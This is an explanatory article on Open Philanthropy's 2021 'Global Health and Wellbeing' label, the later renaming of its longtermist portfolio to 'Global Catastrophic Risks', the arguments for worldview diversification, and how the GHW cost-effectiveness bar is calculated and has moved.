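# "Global Health and Wellbeing": Open Philanthropy's 2021 Label and the Split Between Its Two Portfolios

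## What the label replaced and what it covered

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, named the larger of its two portfolios "Global Health and Wellbeing" (GHW) in June 2021. The portfolio funded malaria nets, vaccines, campaigns to improve the lives of farmed animals, laboratory science and attempts to change public policy. Staff had been calling it "near-termist", in contrast to the "longtermist" portfolio, which funded work on advanced AI and pandemics. The label is still in use, although Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

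Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to give charities the kind of scrutiny they had practised at a hedge fund. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna set up in 2011 with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of the software company Asana. In a conversation published in 2026 by Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna recalled that the couple built a separate project with GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff. The project began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and became an independent organisation in 2017, according to *Alexander Berger*, Coefficient Giving's biography of its chief executive. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total ever. Tuna said that over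 $200 million came from donors other than herself and Moskovitz that year.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future deserves great weight. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* lists three premises for it: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse. Someone who accepts all three has reason to care a great deal about anything that could end human civilisation or permanently set its course. The view has many supporters in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to help others most, but others in the movement doubt that anyone can act on it reliably.

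### The June 2021 announcement

Karnofsky introduced the label in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, which announced Berger's promotion to co-chief executive. Berger had worked with him since 2011, and the two now reported separately to the board. Karnofsky described this as formalising an existing division of labour, in which Berger had for some time led the causes aimed at verifiable impact within our lifetimes, while Karnofsky had moved towards those aimed at the very long run. Berger's side had more than half of the organisation's employees and giving.

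The table compares the causes Karnofsky listed in 2021 with the menu on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025, the organization's last year under that name.

| Portfolio | Causes in 2021 | Causes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing | Global health and development, including charities that GiveWell recommends; scientific research; farm animal welfare; criminal justice reform; others | Global health and development; global health research and development; global public health policy; global aid policy; economic growth in low- and middle-income countries; abundance and growth; scientific research; farm animal welfare; effective giving and careers |
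| Longtermist, later Global Catastrophic Risks | Potential risks from advanced AI; biosecurity and pandemic preparedness; increasing the number of people who work to safeguard the long-run future | Potential risks from advanced AI; biosecurity and pandemic preparedness; forecasting; capacity building |

The name suggests bed nets, but the label also covered less obvious causes, such as chicken welfare and criminal justice reform in the United States. Criminal justice was no longer listed by 2025. The two portfolios also overlapped in subject. Pandemics belonged to Karnofsky's side, yet *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reported that the scientific research team on Berger's side had joined the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations in an initiative to develop antiviral drugs for future pandemics. Both sides also supported the effective altruism movement, one with a longtermist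 focus and the other with a GHW focus.

Karnofsky named three differences between how the teams worked. The GHW team put more weight on evidence, precedent and track record, whereas the longtermist team often chose problems that had little of any of these. The GHW team could also more often expect recognisable results within about ten years and change course along the way, while some key premises of longtermist work might not become clear for decades. Finally, the teams measured success differently. GHW grants had to increase wellbeing or health (measured in a unit such as years of life) anywhere in the world, while longtermist grants had to raise the probability of a good future that lasts a very long time.

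Karnofsky qualified the contrast himself. The GHW team also backed projects with a low chance of success and a large payoff, such as policy advocacy and scientific research, and the longtermist team could learn something from intermediate results. The teams therefore differed only by degree in evidence and feedback. They differed more sharply in what they were trying to increase, and the new name reflected that difference.

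### Why "near-termism" had to go

Open Philanthropy had previously called the work near-termist. Berger said in a 2021 podcast interview that the word had arisen more or less by accident, as the opposite of longtermism, and had replaced "short-termism", which he called "even more of a slur". The staff then spent a long time brainstorming alternatives and surveyed people inside and outside the organisation. "Global health and wellbeing" came out as the best option. "Evident impact" came about third in the survey, as Berger remembered it.

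He could see the appeal of "evident impact", which described the habit of looking for feedback and improving over time. But he thought it named a method, while the team's goal was to maximise health and wellbeing, not feedback loops for their own sake. However, "evident impact" would have shown outsiders how Berger's team differed from Karnofsky's, whereas longtermists also want global health and wellbeing, for many more people over a much longer time.

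Karnofsky's announcement gave two reasons for the change. The new name described the outcomes the team was most directly trying to improve, and the old one falsely implied that the team did not value future generations.

That false impression also makes "near-term causes" a poor description of the portfolio. The phrase suggests one of two philosophical positions. The first discounts benefits simply because they come later, so that relieving a headache today counts for more than relieving the same headache in a hundred years. The second, from population ethics (the branch of moral philosophy concerned with who will exist and how many), is that people alive now have a stronger claim on us than people not yet born. Berger said that the first position seemed to have few defenders and that he did not hold it himself. He said that views about discounting or population ethics were "very much not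 how we think about it".

His own case began with the opportunities. A donor can save many lives now, check along the way whether the work is succeeding, and plausibly say at the end that it made a difference. Someone could value a life in 2500 exactly as much as a life today and still buy bed nets, because she knows how to protect a child from malaria but not how to help anyone in 2500. She would then disagree with longtermists largely about what anyone can predict and achieve.

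The gloss is also wrong about timing. GHW has funded research on the mechanisms of ageing, which may take decades to help anyone, while the dangers covered by the other portfolio might arrive much sooner.

### From "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks"

Two years later, Open Philanthropy renamed the other portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" (GCR) for the same reason. It explains in its glossary that these risks "aren't only relevant in the long term" and could threaten many people's lives in the near future, and that the new name is a better parallel to "Global Health and Wellbeing".

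Open Philanthropy replaced the "Longtermism" name with "Global Catastrophic Risks" between May and September 2023. Berger's annual review of 10 May still referred to a "Longtermism portfolio". By 26 September, Open Philanthropy had published "New Roles on Our Global Catastrophic Risks Team", and its recruitment page that autumn described the team as "formerly known as the Longtermism team". The group that recruits and supports people in the field also changed its name, from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

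The arrangement with two chief executives ended in the same months. Karnofsky went on leave in March to work on AI safety. Karnofsky (2023) announced in July, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, that he would stay on as director of AI strategy and that Emily Oehlsen would take over GHW. Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024.

Not every longtermist welcomed the new name. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, a set of short posts on the movement's discussion forum, Barnes (2023) noted that effective altruist organisations were generally moving from "longtermism" to "catastrophic risks" and said he was mildly against the change. He accepted that the new framing would probably attract more money and more people, but he worried about what it left out.

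A disaster that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone are both global catastrophes, but if the survivors of the first can rebuild, a longtermist will think the second incomparably worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing. The name doesn't distinguish between them. It also leaves out how good the future would be after a catastrophe is prevented. Barnes illustrated this with rough numbers, in which preventing extinction might lift humanity from 0% to 1% of its potential, whereas moving from that mediocre future to a great one would be worth 99 times as much. Work towards a great future includes trying to change civilisation's long-run trajectory, reforming institutions, and saving money to give later, and little of it looks like preventing a catastrophe. Barnes also guessed that public relations explained nearly all of the name change, and thought it somewhat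 deceptive to recruit people with one reason while acting on another.

Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied on behalf of the organisation, which recommends charities and funds to donors. It had made a similar change, renaming one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". Townsend said that he found longtermism compelling, that the wider drift disappointed him, and that it did affect what people prioritise. But he denied that public relations had driven his own organisation's decision. Giving What We Can wanted donors to be able to support a cause area for different reasons. One donor might want to protect future generations, and another might think the danger in the next few decades large enough to justify the gift for the sake of people alive today. The organisation would still recommend projects in the area that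 made sense only to a longtermist.

This is a good answer on motive, at least for Giving What We Can, but only a partial one on substance. The label "reducing global catastrophic risks" can cover donors with many different reasons for preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't obviously cover a project to turn a mediocre future into a great one.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy also joined the discussion. She agreed with some of Barnes's concerns but said that for her the shift was mostly not about public relations. The timing supports her account, because she had circulated a draft of her argument in the summer of 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent longtermist donor, collapsed that November. She argued that many people doing outreach in the name of longtermism cared mainly about catastrophic risks, or about AI in particular, and would do better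 to say so. Her growing expectation that powerful AI would come soon had strengthened that view.

Another participant, who worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the work was privately a longtermist. Barnes asked whether someone with almost no belief in longtermism, and no special loyalty to any group, would do more good by giving to AI risk than to animals or global health, and the researcher said yes. If that is right, a separate GHW portfolio is harder to justify, because the case for it can no longer rest on the idea that AI safety is only for people who care about the distant future.

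The cause lists suggest that Open Philanthropy dropped little from its own grantmaking under the new name. The portfolio consisted of AI, biosecurity and recruitment in 2021, and in 2025 it included all three plus forecasting. The stated test for grants became narrower, however. In 2021 Karnofsky's team asked how much a grant raised the chance of a long and good future. In the glossary's example, the question is how much a grant reduces the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. A project that improved the far future without averting a disaster could pass the first test but not the second. Both questions are only examples of what staff ask, so they are weak evidence of how anyone decided on a particular grant.

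In 2025 the AI programme moved partly in the other direction, changing its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI". *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program* mentions work to keep humanity from missing the best possible outcomes, which is close to what Barnes feared the language of risk would crowd out.

### The label since November 2025

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that the old name had caused confusion with other organisations, and that many outsiders thought it was another name for Good Ventures, even as work with other donors was growing. The programmes became funds that any large donor can join. Two already worked this way, one against lead poisoning and one for economic growth and scientific progress. The organisation continued to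 divide its money among several worldviews. In an essay published on the day of the name change (Coefficient Giving, 2025), Berger still used "global health and wellbeing" for the work whose different outcomes staff try to compare on a common scale.

Inside the organisation, the phrase now names both a division and a single fund. Otis Reid is the division's executive director, and Coefficient Giving's *Otis Reid* lists global health and development, policy advocacy and the worst practices of factory farms among his responsibilities. The fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Health & Wellbeing Opportunities*, spends most of its money on organisations that GiveWell recommends and some of it on areas that might later get funds of their own. Giving What We Can also has a "Global Health and Wellbeing Fund" and passes the donations on to GiveWell. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours still divides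 the grantmaker's causes into "Global Health & Wellbeing, and Longtermism" on its job board page, *Coefficient Giving*.

AI now appears under the GHW name too. In 2026 the organisation invited proposals on "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI" and expected to spend $10 million to $30 million. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, says the money is for research, policy and building up the field, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. It adds that the call is not about developing new AI tools for particular health outcomes.

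## Why the money was divided between worldviews

Open Philanthropy divided its money between worldviews before it named the two portfolios. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why it supported malaria nets, chicken welfare and AI safety all at once. Open Philanthropy wanted to do as much good as possible with each dollar, and a donor with that aim should seemingly find the best of the three and give everything to it.

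He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. They can be beliefs about morality (do chickens matter?), facts (can anyone influence the far future?) or method (how far should a donor trust a calculation based on guesses?), and the three are often hard to separate. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources behind each worldview the donor finds highly plausible, but it doesn't specify how much each should get.

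### Hens and bed nets

GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate cage-free campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Karnofsky assumed that this made each hen's life 25% better for two years. That makes 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years per dollar, or one hen-year for a cent.

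If a year of a hen's life is worth as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. They still do 100 to 1,000 times as much if a human year is worth 10 to 100 hen-years, but they do no good at all if hens do not suffer in a way that matters morally. The two causes are equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought the right ratio was unlikely to be close to that figure.

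Averaging over the uncertainty about how much hens matter doesn't make the split much more even. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that hens count 1% as much as humans and a 90% chance that they count for nothing. The average weight is 0.1%, and at that weight the campaigns still do ten times as much good per dollar as the nets. A donor using a common metric would therefore give nearly all the money to one cause or the other.

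The far future has the same effect on a larger scale. Karnofsky wrote in a January 2018 update for Open Philanthropy that his intuitions leaned against giving great weight to people who might never exist. But he saw a chance of well over 10% that he would come to think preventing extinction was worth at least a trillion times more than the number of lives saved today would suggest. A 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier still averages out to a hundred billion, which would put preventing extinction far ahead of work on hens or bed nets.

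### When spreading the money does more good

An investor diversifies to avoid ruin. Karnofsky did not use that reason, because a foundation that fails to do any good suffers nothing like bankruptcy, and he was happy to take the risk if the possible good was large enough. His first argument was about diminishing returns. In causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed, tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities, and ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. (He made an exception for cash transfers to poor people, where returns hardly diminish.)

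Now imagine ten worldviews. One share of the money does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. A donor who gives one share to each achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. If she puts all ten shares into the best worldview, she achieves only 10 units, because ten shares there do just twice as much good as one.

The result depends on the assumption that the best worldview is five times as good as the others. If it is *b* times as good, spreading yields *b* + 9 and concentrating yields 2*b*, so spreading yields more only when *b* is below 9.

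| How many times as good the best worldview is | Good done by spreading | Good done by concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 109 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,009 | 20,000 |

Unequal shares would do more good than equal ones. If ten times the money does twice the good at every scale, the donor in the first row does best by giving the favoured worldview ten times as much as each of the others, about 53% of the total, and would achieve nearly 16 units. In the third row, the same calculation gives the favoured worldview about 99%. On the 2016 figures, a donor who thinks a hen counts for a hundredth of a human must rate the campaigns 100 times as good as the nets. That puts her in the third row, where diminishing returns give her almost no reason to buy nets.

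Karnofsky limited the argument to worldviews with reasonably similar expected value. He tended to think that the plausible ones were roughly similar, even though the calculations suggested otherwise. This was partly because he was unsure of his whole way of calculating expected value, and partly because he saw intelligent people who knew the case for each worldview and still rejected it.

He also considered hidden mistakes. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. Spreading then yields at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the apparent best yields about 208 on average. This gain also depends on diminishing returns, because without them concentrating would yield 1,040 on average, slightly more than spreading.

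### Arguments that need no common scale

Karnofsky's next argument treats the worldviews as people with different values, who would disagree whatever the evidence, rather than as rival guesses at the same truth. Suppose these people must decide how to use their resources before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others will put some money into the causes each of them cares about most, up to the point of diminishing returns. Under the rule that ten times the money does twice the good, the rich person gives up about half of what she could have achieved by her own standard, and the others gain a great deal by theirs. They can make this agreement without settling how many hens count as much as one person.

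Karnofsky called this thought experiment a kind of "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, though he acknowledged differences from Rawls's version. The agreement is imaginary, and a donor who believes that one of the parties is wrong about hens may not feel bound by it. The thought experiment also doesn't settle which worldviews should be included.

The 2018 update from Open Philanthropy gives a more formal reason to doubt that a common scale exists, which is that changing only the unit of value can reverse a donor's decision. Suppose she is unsure between an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken counts for at least 1% of a human, and a human-centric view, on which it counts for nothing. If her unit is an improved human life, a chicken is worth at least 0.01 on the first view and 0 on the second. Even a 10% chance of the animal-inclusive view then gives a chicken an average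 value of at least 0.001, enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If her unit is instead an improved chicken life, a human is worth at most 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric one. Even a 10% chance of the human-centric view then makes a human's average value astronomical, so the money goes to humans.

Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive, because the animal-inclusive view implies that more is at stake in the world as a whole, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing. The reversal doesn't prove that comparison is impossible. Someone can still average if they have a good reason to hold the value of a human life fixed, but that reason has to come from outside the calculation.

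Some people ignore chickens because they distrust explicit guesses about how much a chicken's life is worth, and some ignore the far future because speculation about it seems to have a poor record. Multiplying guesses together can't fairly test these doubts, because doing so assumes that the doubts are mistaken.

Karnofsky also appealed to intuition with a hypothetical donor who has $100 million and values a year of chicken life at 0.5% of a human one. Cage-free reforms improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, which she counts as 5 human years, while GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one human year. She then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. This is about 1,000 times better than anything else she could do for people, but at 2 human years per dollar, it is still less cost-effective by her count than the cage-free reforms. Karnofsky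 thought there was a strong case for funding the treatment anyway. Under what he called the "outlier opportunities" principle, a donor should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good by one worldview's standard for a huge and unusual amount by another's. He also suggested that the first money behind any worldview might count as such an opportunity, since it pays for staff and for the best grants.

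### The practical reasons

Some reasons were practical rather than philosophical. Karnofsky expected his views to change over ten years, and a foundation that already has staff and contacts in several causes can shift its focus quickly when that happens. Criminal justice reform produces results fairly soon, so the foundation could learn things from it that it could not learn from work on global catastrophes. Donors who believed in only one of the causes could still find the foundation's advice useful. Casual observers who wondered about its motives for funding an unusual cause could look at the more familiar causes it funded.

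Variety also helps a foundation judge itself. If it bets everything on one long shot, it will probably fail even if it chose well, and if it succeeds, that may be luck. With ten different long shots, it can hope for at least one success, and if none comes, it has some evidence that it is doing something wrong.

These reasons favour having several programmes but give little guidance on how large each should be. They also apply mainly to large funders. Karnofsky did not think that someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or anyone highly confident in one cause, should diversify in this way.

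### The 2018 plan

The January 2018 update turned the idea into a tentative plan. Karnofsky started from two disagreements, over whether animals count and whether to focus on the long-term future, which give four worldviews. Long-termists who count animals and long-termists who don't would fund much the same things, so he merged them, leaving three. The standard for the long-termist worldview is how much a grant improves the odds of a good long-run future, and Karnofsky's team still used it in 2021. The standard for the near-termist, human-centric worldview is how much a grant improves human lives over a shorter period, perhaps counting only improvements that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. The near-termist, animal-inclusive standard covers a similar period but gives significant weight to animals.

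Each worldview would have its own bucket of money and its own standard. Staff would compare a long-termist grant with the last dollar they would otherwise spend from that bucket, not with bed nets. Open Philanthropy gave up the single benchmark it had used to decide whether to make a grant or save the money.

Karnofsky wanted more money to go to worldviews that staff found more credible, and to those with more at stake. An equal split would be simplest, but he considered it blunt and unprincipled. He also imagined the worldviews as agents who could strike deals. For example, the long-termist agent might receive extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century rose above some level, and give money up if the risk fell below another.

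Karnofsky thought he would probably recommend at least 50% of all available capital for the long-termist buckets. He considered the opportunities there strikingly good and largely neglected by other philanthropists, and the stakes enormous if the long-termists were right. He also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, and about 10% of capital for "straightforward charity". He warned that all these figures could easily change dramatically, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

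Karnofsky used "straightforward charity" to mean giving that clearly aims to help the less fortunate and does not depend on exotic or speculative claims. For the near future this meant GiveWell's recommendations, and the 10% figure was the starting point for a $75 million grant to GiveWell's top charities for 2017. Karnofsky admitted that he had no fully satisfying argument for this bucket, but observed that a version of himself who had never studied AI risk would instinctively distrust him if he left it out. Other board members worried more about self-deception in an organisation that had taken on so many ambitious projects.

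In 2021, Open Philanthropy grouped its two near-termist worldviews, the human-centric and the animal-inclusive, under the label "Global Health and Wellbeing." The two had been divided over how much animals count morally relative to humans, and that question was still open within the portfolio, although the shared name suggests a single standard.

### Objections to the buckets

Ariel Simnegar (2023) calculated in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* that animals had received an average of 17% of near-termist money a year, and proposed raising this share over several years towards a majority. Open Philanthropy had itself paid for research by the think tank Rethink Priorities on how much animals' welfare counts. By Simnegar's reading, the results made cage-free campaigns about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities on average, and perhaps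 100 times for the next dollar. On that reading, even someone who valued a unit of human welfare 100 times as highly as the same unit in another animal would favour the cage-free campaigns.

Simnegar did not think worldview diversification was an adequate defence. In several years, Open Philanthropy had given most of its long-termist money to AI risk, although thoughtful people disagreed about AI too. And giving a majority to animals would still leave plenty for people, so the funding would remain diversified.

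Oehlsen, who led grantmaking for GHW, replied that human and animal work each had its own rough bar for funding. Open Philanthropy estimated the gap between them to be "within one order of magnitude, not three", which she considered well within the margin of error. The 2016 figure of 200 hens per dollar had come from a quick calculation after the first successes in the United States. Seven years later, Open Philanthropy had already funded many of the strongest opportunities. It also gave animals less moral weight than Rethink Priorities did.

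If she was right about the gap, hens and nets fell within the narrow range that Karnofsky had thought unlikely, and the argument from diminishing returns applied to them. But the estimate put hens and people on one scale, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no common scale exists. Oehlsen said that her team had not tested its methods for such comparisons and was unsure whether it should try to equalise the value of the last dollar across the two areas. If the team became confident that it should, and found large differences, she expected the allocation to change, though not immediately, because programme staff would need notice.

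Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objected to fixed annual budgets. Suppose that in the first year, moving $1 million from animals to health would gain 10 units of health and lose 2 units of animal welfare. In the second year, health has poorer opportunities and animals have better ones, so moving $1 million back would gain 5 units of animal welfare and lose 4 of health. A donor who makes both moves ends up with 6 more units of health and 3 more of animal welfare than one who keeps the budgets fixed. That is better by the standards of both worldviews, however the donor weighs animal welfare against human health.

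Sempere said that he had little insight into how Open Philanthropy worked internally and that its scheme was probably more sophisticated. The 2018 plan allowed deals, and a bucket could save its money in a poor year, though saving alone would not let it borrow in a good one. But the plan also favoured stable budgets, which help specialists plan, and Sempere's objection applies more strongly the more stable the budgets are. He regarded trading as a hack and preferred to estimate the relative value of outcomes directly, though he admitted that such estimates were at an early stage for animals and very rudimentary for speculative long-term work.

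Other critics accepted diversification but disputed the choice of worldviews. Chappell (2026), in *The train to crazy town*, recommends sharing resources among "subagents" who each represent a credible moral perspective, so that none dominates. Two years earlier, he had argued that Open Philanthropy's worldviews did not justify its actual giving. He objected mainly to the human-centric, near-termist bucket, because a concern for the near term gives no reason to leave out animals and might favour helping vast numbers of shrimp over helping poor people. He argued that the priority given to poor people comes from common sense rather than near-termism.

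Chappell proposed a different justification for the same three areas. Animal welfare would represent pure suffering reduction, global health would represent reliable growth in what humanity is able to do, and work on extinction would represent long shots with very high impact. The case for bed nets would then be that healthy people go on to work, learn and help others. This explains why a donor might support both bed nets and hen welfare, but it may not justify the existing grants. A donor who wanted to increase human capacities might prefer to fund education, or to help people better placed to contribute than the very poorest. Chappell answered that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that saving lives there would probably still come first. Many donors also think a child's life is worth saving whatever she goes on to do, and his version makes that reason secondary.

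Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*, argued that GHW contained too few worldviews. The framework mainly traded off extra income against extra years of life, and Plant thought it relied on conflicting theories of wellbeing to do so. He argued that a funder committed to backing every plausible worldview should include one that measures success by people's own reports of happiness and life satisfaction. There is no obvious limit to such additions, since philosophers can supply many plausible theories, and each new bucket makes it harder to concentrate on the best grants. But the 2016 definition gives no rule for excluding a plausible worldview.

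### The current statement

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* is undated, but it uses the organisation's new name, so this version dates from November 2025 or later. The organisation's website still had the same wording in November 2026.

It lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. Animals have their own worldview again, although factory farming still belongs to the GHW division. The description of the GHW worldview has also changed. This worldview now generally prioritizes "evidence, feedback, and measurable gains in wellbeing", which is close to "evident impact", the name Berger turned down in 2021.

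The order of the arguments has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky began with expected value and was unsure whether anyone could compare different worldviews meaningfully. Coefficient Giving now considers incommensurability the most compelling argument. This is the idea that worldviews may have no shared scale because they disagree about what kind of thing matters. It offers diminishing returns as a supporting argument for readers who believe in a common scale, and concedes that this argument is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better than the rest.

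This makes the case less vulnerable to figures like those for the hens, but more dependent on a position that Coefficient Giving itself calls controversial. The organization generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It has no precise formula and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

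## How each portfolio judges a grant

Staff in Global Health and Wellbeing estimate how much good a grant will do per dollar and compare that estimate with a minimum they call the bar. Staff in Global Catastrophic Risks rank grants against one another and fund those above a cut-off.

### Working out the multiple

GHW staff express the good a grant does per dollar as a multiple, such as 1,000x. Open Philanthropy explained in a technical post in November 2021 that 1x is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

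To put health on this scale, staff count disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. A death that costs someone ten years counts as ten DALYs, and ten years with an illness 20% as bad as death count as two. Suppose a charity asks for $1 million to vaccinate children:

1. Staff estimate the benefit, say 20,000 DALYs averted.
2. They value each DALY at $100,000, which makes the benefit worth $2 billion.
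3. They divide by the cost. $2 billion ÷ $1 million = 2,000x.
4. They compare the result with the bar.

This charity averts a DALY for $50. In 2024 the bar was slightly over 2,000x, so the grant would have been borderline. On 23 July 2026 the organisation cut the bar to about 1,000x, or $100 per DALY (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The same grant would now pass easily. Staff can also divide the $2 billion by the bar to find the most they should pay for the benefit. That maximum was about $1 million in 2024 and is about $2 million now.

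Open Philanthropy measures income gains on the same scale, using a logarithm. A 1% rise in income counts the same for everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who is 100 times poorer. Raising one person's income from *a* to *b* for a year is worth $50,000 × ln(*b*/*a*). In its glossary, Open Philanthropy illustrated the 2024 bar with a $1 grant that raises four people's incomes by 1% for a year. The formula gives 4 × $50,000 × ln(1.01), or about $1,990 of value for the $1 spent, which is close to 2,000x.

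The glossary also puts the value of doubling someone's income at $50,000, which can't be right. The technical post assigns the $50,000 to one unit of natural-log income, and a doubling is only 0.69 of a unit, or about $34,700. If a doubling were worth $50,000, the same example would come to about $2,870, and an extra dollar for someone with a $50,000 income would be worth $1.44 instead of $1.

The $100,000 value of a DALY is a judgement. Until 2021 the figure was $50,000, partly because Berger had thought it wrong to value a year of life at much more than average American output per person. He later decided this was a mistake. A survey commissioned by GiveWell had found that poor families in Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life as highly as 2.1 to 3.8 years of income, while GiveWell's own weights implied about 1.6. Open Philanthropy chose 2 years, partly because a round number reflected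 the uncertainty.

Staff also have to decide how many DALYs a death represents. Open Philanthropy adopted GiveWell's weights, which imply about 51 DALYs when a young child dies of malaria. Using life expectancy in Kenya would give 68, and using the Global Burden of Disease study's method would give more than 84. A charity that saves a child's life for $5,000 scores 1,020x at 51 DALYs, just above the present bar, but would score 1,680x at 84. Open Philanthropy warned in 2021 that both the bar and the estimates could be off by more than a factor of two.

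### How the bar moves

Staff want to fund the best opportunities first, so the bar should fall when they expect more money and rise when they expect less. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes the bar's rise in 2023 to declining assets, changes in how the portfolio divided its money and the discovery of better opportunities. The cut in July 2026 followed a sharp increase in the money Coefficient Giving expected from Good Ventures and other donors, much of it dependent on volatile assets.

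| From | Bar | Value placed on a DALY | Most a grant could pay to avert a DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | $50,000 | $500 |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | $50,000 | $50 |
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |
| 2023 | about 2,100x | $100,000 | $48 |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $100,000 | $50 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 |

The required multiple stayed the same in 2021, but a health programme could now spend twice as much per DALY averted and still meet it. The bar fell by only about 20% for GiveWell's usual mix of health and income benefits, because income gains kept their old value and a child's death counted for fewer DALYs.

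### Why GiveWell's charities set the standard

The original 100x came from cash transfers. The charity GiveDirectly gives money to people whose incomes are roughly a hundredth of the American average, so each dollar it gives scores about 100x. A donor could give away billions this way, and so had little reason to make a grant that did less good.

By the end of 2018, GiveWell had seven charities that it thought were about 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash, and they could use far more money than they had. Berger concluded in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019) that the bar should be closer to 1,000x. A funder that makes a 300x grant while a 1,000x charity is short of money gives up most of the good it could have done.

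Berger checked 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research for which staff had made rough estimates. All 33 reached 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x, and one of these, to Target Malaria, an ambitious scientific project against the disease, made up more than half the money in the eight. He suspected that the estimates were too generous, because programme officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend and often left out diminishing returns or the chance that the research behind a policy would fail to replicate. Still, the average weighted by grant size was slightly above 1,000x, so a few very good grants could justify the rest.

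Berger hoped to do better by aiming research and advocacy at the problems of poor countries. In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021), he estimated that GiveWell's top charities were about ten times as good as cash. His team had found causes "in the ballpark" of those charities, but none that were ten times better than them and could absorb a lot of money.

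Open Philanthropy gave a reason to expect this. About 5 million children under five died each year, and preventing all those deaths at GiveWell's level of cost-effectiveness would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year. An opportunity ten times as cost-effective that could absorb over $3 billion a year would therefore have to do as much good as preventing all those deaths. Smaller opportunities could still be that cost-effective, and Open Philanthropy expected most of GHW's growth to come from new causes.

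In December 2025 Coefficient Giving concluded that its own marginal grants and GiveWell's would be about equally cost-effective in 2026, at roughly 2,000x. GiveWell (2025) reported the same finding when it announced the new funding.

The two organisations had compared their methods by assessing samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, where Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in a 2022 exercise. GiveWell was more sceptical about how often policy campaigns succeed and how long their effects last. Nobody had settled the question, and Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and adopted a correction of 1.6. Partly as a result, GiveWell's charities and Coefficient Giving's other work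 came out level. If Coefficient Giving had accepted GiveWell's view, GiveWell's charities would have looked better.

The two funders' bars were no longer level by July 2026. *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported that GiveWell had lowered its bar from 8 to 6 times its own benchmark, and that it expected to fund everything it found above the new bar. Coefficient Giving's new bar of 1,000x translates to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so a grant that only just met GiveWell's bar would do about a third more good per dollar than one that only just met Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving expected its extra money to narrow the gap. If GiveWell did not lower its bar further, Coefficient Giving would consider raising its own or moving more of its GHW money to GiveWell.

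### The separate bar for animals

None of these figures apply to farm animal welfare, which has its own bar. GHW therefore has no single measure of success.

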